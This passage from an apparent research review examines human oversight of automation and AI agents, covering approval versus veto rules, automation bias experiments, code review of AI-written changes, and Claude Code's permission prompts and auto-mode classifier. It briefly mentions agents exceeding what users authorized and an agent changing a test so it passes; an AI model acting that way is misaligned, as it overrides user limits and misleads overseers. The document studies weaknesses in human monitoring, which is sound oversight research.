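5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the human.

Level 5 is management by consent, or explicit approval, and level 6 is management by exception, or approval by silence. Commit-then-review is closest to level 7, since developers hear about a change after it is in the code.

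The definition of level 6 has become looser. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*, gives the 1978 wording, in which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Later versions give the human only a restricted time to veto. For a maintainer who is away for a week, AUTOSEL's seven-day window meets the later definition but not the original one.

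### Direct comparisons of approval and veto

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared a machine that waited for the operator's consent with one that acted unless the operator objected. Their operators controlled up to four simulated aircraft. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that the operators performed clearly better when the machine waited for consent. They also performed better that way than under fully manual control.

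Accounts of Ruff's 2004 follow-up study conflict. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that it found no difference. Reynolds writes that operators in the same study had a higher workload and performed worse under management by exception.

Reynolds then ran his own comparison with 24 university students. Each student flew one simulated mission under management by consent and one under management by exception. In each mission, the student checked 15 aerial images in which software had marked vehicles as threats. Reynolds set the software to be right 80% of the time. Under management by consent, the student had to accept or reject every image. Under management by exception, the computer processed an image after 15 seconds unless the student stepped in, and the student could press a hold button to restart the 15 seconds.

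The students processed 95.5% of images correctly under consent and 95.6% under exception. They also rated their workload and their own awareness almost the same under both. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) later reported no significant difference.

This is unsurprising, because the timer hardly ever ran out. No student let the computer process more than one image, and they took less than four seconds per image on average. The students had so little to review that they could deal with almost every image themselves, and the four-probability model also predicts almost no gap between the rules when that happens.

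Motivation may also have helped. An earlier study with the same missions found accuracy of 89% under consent and 88% under exception, but its participants took about 1.4 seconds longer per image under exception, apparently because some relied on the timer. The best performer in that study won $20. Reynolds offered $100 and thought the larger prize might explain his students' faster responses, but few code reviewers have a similar incentive to answer before the deadline.

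Which rule people prefer seems to depend on how busy they are. According to Reynolds, earlier research found that airline pilots preferred management by consent but shifted toward management by exception when workload, complexity or time pressure was high. If code reviewers are similar, a team may adopt approval by silence when its members have the least time to read.

In another experiment, reported in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants did better and felt less stress when a drone needed their consent or they could veto its actions than when they worked by hand or with advice alone. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent. One participant commented, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing."

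### Thirty seconds to stop a strike

Cummings and Mitchell gave their operators much more to do. Twelve people, including students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy a series of targets on schedule. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events, such as new threats or system failures, and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

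| Group | Approximate level | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule as text |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the schedule as a color-coded timeline |
| Active | 4 | Also predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule |
| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons itself after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto |

Commanders sometimes canceled a target during a mission. They announced this in a chat window, and the operator had to make sure that no aircraft attacked it. In the super-active group, the computer fired when an aircraft was armed, at its planned target and on time. A strike on a canceled target could meet these conditions, so the operator had to remember the chat message when the veto box appeared elsewhere on the screen. Reviewers of kernel commit 66f99628eb24 had a similar problem, because the regression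 report was in a separate email thread.

Judging by their answers to questions during the mission, the super-active operators understood current events best, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. They were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next, and they fired on more wrong targets than the passive and active groups did. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) also noted that management by exception did best on several performance measures but had more cases in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target.

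Cummings and Mitchell suspected that automation bias had led the operators to let the computer fire without checking each strike against the updated orders. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Operators hit only eight wrong targets in the experiment, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The manual group also hit more wrong targets than the passive and active groups, and its members fired every weapon themselves, so leaving the firing to a computer can't explain their errors.

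Workload had a clearer effect. Operators hit seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quieter ones, a significant difference. The busy sessions nominally offered three chances to hit a canceled target instead of two, but that explains only a small part of the gap. For an engineer reviewing AI-written code, the number of changes may therefore matter at least as much as the rule.

The experiment did not cleanly test explicit approval, because no group had to approve each shot. The active group came closest, but its computer only recommended schedule changes (level 4), and its operators fired the shots themselves. They had the lowest scores in the busy sessions. Cummings and Mitchell attributed this mainly to a display that highlighted possible bottlenecks well in advance, which led operators to request too many delays. A different display might have removed the problem. Requiring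 approval for each shot would not have guaranteed careful checking, since pilots asked to approve a machine's proposals also miss errors.

Cummings and Mitchell also compared how two overloaded operators coped. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for almost five minutes and missed six targets. A code reviewer might do better by reading a few changes carefully than by skimming them all, provided the changes she ignores don't merge by default.

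Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception may be unsuitable when a wrong action would have severe consequences, as with weapons, and more suitable for tasks such as reconnaissance. The harm from delay also matters. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern tested six pilots on alerts that told them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In one condition, the computer changed the aircraft's altitude after five seconds unless the pilot rejected the change. Pilots responded in 3.5 seconds on average, compared with more than ten when they had to enter the change themselves, and compliance with the alerts rose from 74% or less to 90%. However, the computer always followed the alert correctly, so the pilots had no bad proposals to catch.

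Higher degrees of automation reduce workload and improve routine performance but make people worse at taking over when the automation fails, according to a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues described in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. But more automation doesn't always make people check less. In an experiment described in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), operators took longer to plan routes when automation was high because they spent time verifying an aid they knew was imperfect.

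### Objecting too early or too late

Sheridan and Verplank's list does not specify how a person at level 6 should decide when to veto. Dekker and Woods studied this question in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Under proposals from the 1990s, pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods taught the proposed rules to four experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, then asked them to solve an imagined incident together.

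In the incident, an aircraft reported that it was starting to climb and then lost its radio and its altitude reporting, while rush-hour traffic was about to cross its path. One controller suggested taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. They considered having every pilot announce each maneuver in advance, but one controller said he would be too busy to listen. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft seemed risky, because nobody knew what those behind them would do. A general warning would not have helped much, since nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

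Dekker and Woods concluded that management by exception puts air traffic controllers in a double bind. If they step in early, they have little evidence to justify the disruption, and they may have to take control of many aircraft. If they wait for better evidence, they may have no time left to fix the problem. An automatic alarm doesn't solve this, because someone has to set its threshold, and the alarm will usually go off too early or too late.

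This was an exploratory study with six people, static radar pictures and no time limit. It shows how experts reasoned about the dilemma, but not how often controllers would fail in practice. Dekker and Woods report that other incidents in their series produced the same trade-offs.

The second half of the dilemma mostly disappears when people review documents or code, because the change usually stays the same while the reviewer thinks. The double discount is as easy to find on the last day as on the first, and an objection an hour before the deadline works as well as an early one, provided the reviewer has left herself time to read. The problem returns if the agent keeps revising the change during the window or builds other work on it before anyone has reviewed it. It also returns after the merge, when customers may already be using the new code, or, for government rules, once companies start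 to spend money on compliance.

Early objections are also hard to justify when reviewing documents and code. A reviewer may need two days of testing to confirm a vague suspicion, and under Apache's rules she could not veto a change on suspicion alone. A hold button like the one in Reynolds's simulator could let her pause the approval deadline while she tests. Holds would have to be kept from lasting indefinitely, or reviewers could use them to make every change wait for explicit approval.

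Dekker and Woods also noticed that early interventions are hard to learn from, a problem that applies to code too. If a controller separates two aircraft, nobody finds out whether they would have come too close. A reviewer who blocks a change may never learn whether it would have caused a fault, but she hears about some of the flaws she let through, so her experience may push her toward objecting too often.

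As a remedy, they proposed that the machine continuously show how much difficulty it was having, instead of sounding an alarm when it could no longer cope. A coding agent could similarly report that it needed six attempts to pass the tests, or that it changed a test to make it pass. The engineer would then know where to look first, but an agent that was confidently wrong would give her no such sign.

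The controllers also disliked having some aircraft under their control and others flying freely in the same airspace. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments that support this concern. Operators who assigned tasks to aircraft and then planned the routes did better when both steps had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. With mismatched levels, they seemed to lose track of what the automation was doing. A software team that merges small changes unless someone objects, but holds large ones for approval, could run into the same confusion. A reviewer who thinks a change will wait for her has no reason to hurry, so each notification should state what will happen if she doesn't reply.

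### When more objections make things worse

People can object too often as well as too rarely. The best evidence comes from *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that manages more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decided how much of each product to restock. Some workers could not override it, some could override it freely, and the rest could reduce the recommended quantity for at most two products per machine.

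Unrestricted overrides cut stock by 1.95%, but they also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit of two, stock fell by 1.28%, about two thirds as much, and sales did not fall. Zhao and colleagues found that workers under the limit chose better products to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing, among others.

The four-probability model leaves out this kind of harm because it assumes that the reviewer never objects to a sound change. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are flawed. The reviewer in the model's first example stops 12 of the 50. She also reads 570 of the 950 sound changes. If she wrongly objects to 10% of those, she stops 57, and only 12 of her 69 objections are right. If she grew more suspicious and wrongly objected to twice as many sound changes, her objection rate would almost double, but she would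 catch no more flaws.

In this example, her objections are worth having if letting a flaw through does more than about five times as much harm as wrongly delaying a sound change. That may well be true of a flaw that makes a checkout give away discounts, if the agent can answer a mistaken objection in a few minutes. In vending, the two losses are probably closer in size, since a worker who wrongly cuts an order loses sales and one who wrongly accepts it leaves unsold stock in the machine.

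The vending result fits the evidence reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. The paper also found that explaining an algorithm's output does not generally improve human oversight. If that holds for code, the long explanations in AUTOSEL's emails might not have helped much even if maintainers had read them.

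But people can improve on a system when they have information it lacks. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended. They told researchers they expected increases in demand that the system had not yet detected. The engineer at the online shop may also have such information, for example that customers share discount codes on a forum.

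Copying the vending machine limit directly would be a mistake for code. If a reviewer could object to only two changes in a batch, she would have to let a third dangerous flaw through even though she had found it. A limit makes more sense where each error is small, such as a few extra bottles in a vending machine. A software team could instead limit how many changes a reviewer can put on hold without giving a reason, and allow any number of objections that identify a specific flaw.

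## Experiments in which people must approve and still miss errors

Requiring explicit approval for every change prevents changes from taking effect while they wait for review, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers notice errors. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people asked to check a machine's work often miss its mistakes.

### Pilots who had to consent

In 2001 Olson and Sarter published an experiment in which 30 pilots each flew eight simulated descents under management by consent. Air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions such as a new route or altitude), and the aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry these out. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance gave incompatible instructions or because the automation carried out a reasonable clearance incorrectly.

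Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, particularly when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

A coding agent can easily do more than a reviewer expects. Suppose the online shop's engineer asks for a fix to how discounts are rounded, and the agent also rewrites how the shop records used codes. She checks the rounding, finds it correct and approves the change, missing the double discount introduced by the rewrite she didn't ask for.

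In a survey of 206 airline pilots, the most common reason for preferring management by consent was that it kept them in control. Pilots shift toward management by exception when they are busy or short of time, and the survey found that they also do so for less critical tasks. The pilots in the experiment also missed the most errors under time pressure. Giving up consent at such moments may therefore reduce safety less than it seems to, because hurried approval wasn't providing much protection.

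### Two kinds of automation error

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine did not flag a problem. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's advice even though it is wrong.

In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though other instruments that they knew were reliable contradicted it.

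The shop's engineer faces both risks at once. The automated tests do not detect the double discount, and the agent writes in its summary that the change is ready to merge.

Many commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from an automated aid, happen because people don't check the advice properly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system using an aid that diagnosed faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants accepted it in one experiment and 75% in another. Most of those who accepted it hadn't verified it properly, and few people who checked all the necessary information made the error.

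But checking did not always help. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues also found that some people discounted evidence against the aid and others looked at the evidence without taking it in. In the four-probability model, not checking lowers *a*, and looking at the evidence without taking it in lowers *d*. Discounting the evidence violates the model's assumption that a reviewer who finds a flaw never approves the change.

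One of these experiments, with 56 engineering students, included a form of explicit approval. The students worked by hand or with one of three aids. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the repair steps, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. Automation bias appeared with all three aids, and its strength did not depend on the aid. Having to confirm a repair did not protect students from being misled, though they were no more easily misled than those who carried out the steps themselves.

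Experts also follow wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
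|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The 30% error rate was probably higher than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't predict how many errors radiologists would miss in practice.

### Checking a language model's answers

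In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people had to judge a language model's answers to questions outside their expertise. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's initial answers were right on exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

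Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's initial answer was wrong, although in 20 of those the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall average implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. Their mistaken objections outweighed the useful ones, as with the vending machine workers who overrode the restocking system too freely.

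In the second experiment, people had much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

The freelancers each spent about 16 hours on research and were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Someone who accepted all 48 answers unread would have scored slightly higher, at 75%.

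The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A participant who found that some of the model's claims were true may have taken this as support for its conclusion. A code reviewer could make the same mistake by finding that three functions work and then approving a fourth without checking it.

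Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others did worse than almost everyone, so a group this small can't show whether the AI's answers helped or hurt.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and the participants knew little about the topics. The engineer knows far more about discounts than a typical freelancer knows about Lojban. But expertise may become less of an advantage. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably improved on the model partly because they knew facts the model lacked. As that gap narrows, reviewers will have to rely more on judging arguments, which the participants in these experiments did poorly.

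### Doctors who received planted errors

Physicians are a better comparison for professional code reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

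Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the physicians never saw the errors.

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice instead of harm from bad advice.

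Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some specialists had help from a chatbot. The researchers could not tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, which suggests that the specialists were not copying its assessments. But the comparison tested for copying, not missed errors, so it doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong assessment.

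### Experiments with AI-written code

In the most relevant code review experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity, whether the revision was correct, and whether its label attributed it to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

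This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If so, explicit approval offers the least protection for large, intricate changes, where a team would probably want it most.

Other experiments suggest that an AI label makes reviewers look longer. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all of the code, but some sections were labeled as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% more time looking at labeled code when it was complex, although their eye movements showed no change in how thoroughly they read. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found.

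Reviewers may also prefer human work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose one security patch from each pair. The researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch in each pair, although AI had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the information. Such a prejudice might lead people to reject more AI-written patches without helping them tell which ones are flawed.

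Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 44% said they would withhold approval from an AI-written pull request if they were still uncertain about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one. The questionnaire put the two versions side by side, which may have encouraged people to report a difference. Developers seem less strict with code they generate for themselves. In another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of the 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

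### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In most of these experiments, a quarter to a half of the machine's answers were wrong. A good coding agent makes far fewer mistakes. People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*, so each of the agent's mistakes should be harder to catch.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, using a task loosely modeled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they also become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

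Professionals show the same effect. In a study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 known cancers and 50 normal cases to a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the images showed cancer. The planted cancers were in effect seeded flaws, and they revealed a weakness that a test with many cancers would have hidden.

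Review can therefore get worse as an AI gets better. The table applies the 2005 miss rates to a reviewer who reads every change:

| Agent's output | Flawed changes | Share missed | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, 10% flawed | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1,000 changes, 1% flawed | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 10,000 changes, 1% flawed | 100 | 30% | 30 |

In the second row, the better agent leaves customers safer, with three missed flaws instead of 16. But the number of missed flaws fell only about fivefold, while the agent's flaw rate fell tenfold. In the third row, the team uses the better agent to make ten times as many changes, and more flaws get through than before. The table also assumes that the reviewer keeps reading everything, which is unlikely at 10,000 changes.

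Nobody seems to have measured the low-prevalence effect in code review. Finding a bug in code is different from finding a weapon in an image, so miss rates could be higher or lower than in image searches. People should be especially prone to the effect when they answer approval prompts in coding tools, if most of those prompts concern harmless actions.

Observational data from GitHub are consistent with reviewers paying less attention over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

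Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, a careful reviewer would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. Seeded flaws would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Judging first and giving reasons

One remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs meant to make people think before accepting advice, including one that required them to answer first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, so reviewers might resist them.

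All participants in the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues answered before seeing the model's answer, and they still moved toward its wrong answers. In the first experiment, however, they did barely better than chance on their own, so they had little reason to stick to their initial view.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered first, then saw a model's output, and finally saw its reasoning. When the output was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the problem. The estimates were extremely imprecise, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the result fits the earlier evidence on explaining an algorithm's output.

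An engineer reviewing a discount rule could judge first by listing the ways it might fail before opening the change. She would probably write down "same discount code used twice" and then look for that error. This takes time and works best for code she already understands.

Having to give reasons seems to be a weaker remedy. The physicians in the 2025 trial were graded partly on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the first wave of freelancers could explain their answers for extra pay, while a later wave had to explain theirs. Freelancers without the AI-written list were right 74% of the time in both waves. Neither study isolated the effect of having to give reasons, so a small benefit is possible.

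Reading arguments for both sides looks more promising. In the first experiment, half of the participants saw the model's case for each of the two answers before they talked to it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. A reviewer could ask a coding agent for the best case against merging its own change, and reading it would take only a minute or two.

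### Accountability and a second reviewer

In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. What people are accountable for probably matters a great deal. If the shop's managers mainly track how quickly the engineer clears her queue, naming her as the approver may do little to improve her accuracy.

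Paying people for accuracy has worked less well. The later wave of freelancers earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their research still made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. A bonus may not help people who don't know how to find an error.

A second person may not help much if both trust the same machine. In a 2001 study, Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in professional two-pilot crews. Training about the bias and on-screen prompts to verify the automation had no effect. In earlier calculations, five reviewers caught many more flaws than one, but those calculations assumed that the reviewers worked independently, and two pilots reading the same display do not.

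The second reviewer can also be a machine. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. According to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), developers with the generated review found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The generated review shifted their attention, apparently to the problems it listed.

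A simpler signal worked better for physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. As in the earlier trial, three of its recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light color based on the average judgment of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher.

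This is the best result for any remedy tested with a current language model, but it may overstate what a team would gain. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes its own mistake, models with similar training may make it too and show a green light. It is also unclear from the trial whether the benefit came from the benchmark figure, the traffic light or both.

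Seeing an aid fail may also help. In the experiments that Manzey and colleagues reviewed, people relied on a diagnosis without verifying it more often if they had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training. In their own second experiment, failures affected people more strongly than a record of reliable service did. If this carries over to code, seeded flaws could improve review as well as measure it, provided the team tells reviewers what they missed.

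### Does the rule itself make a difference?

None of the recent experiments with language models isolates the effect of requiring approval instead of waiting for an objection. They compare good advice with bad, or one form of help with another. Reynolds came closest in his veto-window experiment, but his students had too little to review for the rule to matter.

In 2002 Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs with one that also made the repairs unless the operator vetoed them. Surprisingly, people using the second aid spent more time checking the diagnosis and coped better when the automation later failed completely, according to Manzey and colleagues. Perhaps knowing that the aid would act made them more careful. But the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results. The experiment also did not compare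 a veto with a request for approval, because the first aid left the repairs to the operator.

Most of these experiments also required an answer to every question, but reviewers at work can ignore a pull request. In the four-probability model, most of the advantage of explicit approval came from changes that stalled because nobody had read them. A proper test would give two groups of engineers the same AI-written changes, with seeded flaws and more work than they could finish. One group's changes would merge after three days of silence, and the other's would merge only after explicit approval. The researchers would count the flaws that were merged and the sound changes that stalled, and record which changes each engineer had opened.

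## Coding agents and the review of AI-written code

Nobody seems to have run that test, but researchers and companies published a good deal in 2026 about how people supervise coding agents in ordinary work. Someone might catch a mistake at three points. The agent may ask for permission before each action, such as running a command or editing a file. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which a person may review. The project may then merge the change automatically when its tests pass.

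| Review point | Question to settle | Usual rule | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | May the agent take this one action? | Explicit approval, unless the user has turned prompts off | The agent waits |
| Pull request review | May the finished change enter the project? | Explicit approval, if the project requires a reviewer | The change waits |
| Automatic merging, reviewer required | When should the change go in? | Explicit approval | The change waits |
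| Automatic merging, no reviewer required | When should the change go in? | Approval by silence | The change merges |

If a project requires a reviewer, automatic merging only saves someone a click after the reviewer approves. Without that requirement, anyone who wants to object has to do so before the tests finish. At the online shop, this would cut the time to object from three days to perhaps ten minutes, and the tests wouldn't catch the double discount.

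### Permission prompts

The most detailed figures on permission prompts come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

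An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all of the actions were harmless, so it doesn't prove fatigue. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. People may find a plan easier to judge than a command late in a long series, because a plan concerns what they want. But some users may have rejected a plan only because they preferred a different approach.

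Anthropic also commissioned a test from a research vendor, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts.

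The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so these figures probably exaggerate how careless developers are. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes did not change during a session.

Many users had already chosen to give up explicit approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

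In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate AI classifier examines the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

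The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than its user authorized, it caught 83%. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The automated check also does little about ordinary bugs. Claude can edit files inside the project without the classifier checking the edits, because people can review them later. The double discount would be an edit of this kind. Under the old default, the engineer would have seen a prompt for it, though she might well have clicked yes. Under the new default, the pull request may be the first time anyone is asked to look at it.

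### Do experienced users stop overseeing?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of Claude's work) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

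Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. In human-factors terms, they would be moving from management by consent to management by exception. Another interpretation is that these users stop overseeing the agent.

The increase in interruptions counts against the first reading, since people who had stopped watching would interrupt less. But it is weaker evidence for the second reading than it seems, because turning off approval prompts changes how a user stops the agent. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing. Without prompts, she has to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if she stopped the agent less often overall. If a turn included five prompts, a number chosen only for illustration, and she refused 3% of prompts,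 she would refuse at least one in about 14% of turns. That is more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt, so the refusal rate per prompt can't be compared directly with the interruption rate per turn.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct something in only about 3% of turns. The technology news site The Decoder was similarly cautious about the increase, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

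Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions would fall as the agent improved whether staff were supervising it carefully or had become complacent.

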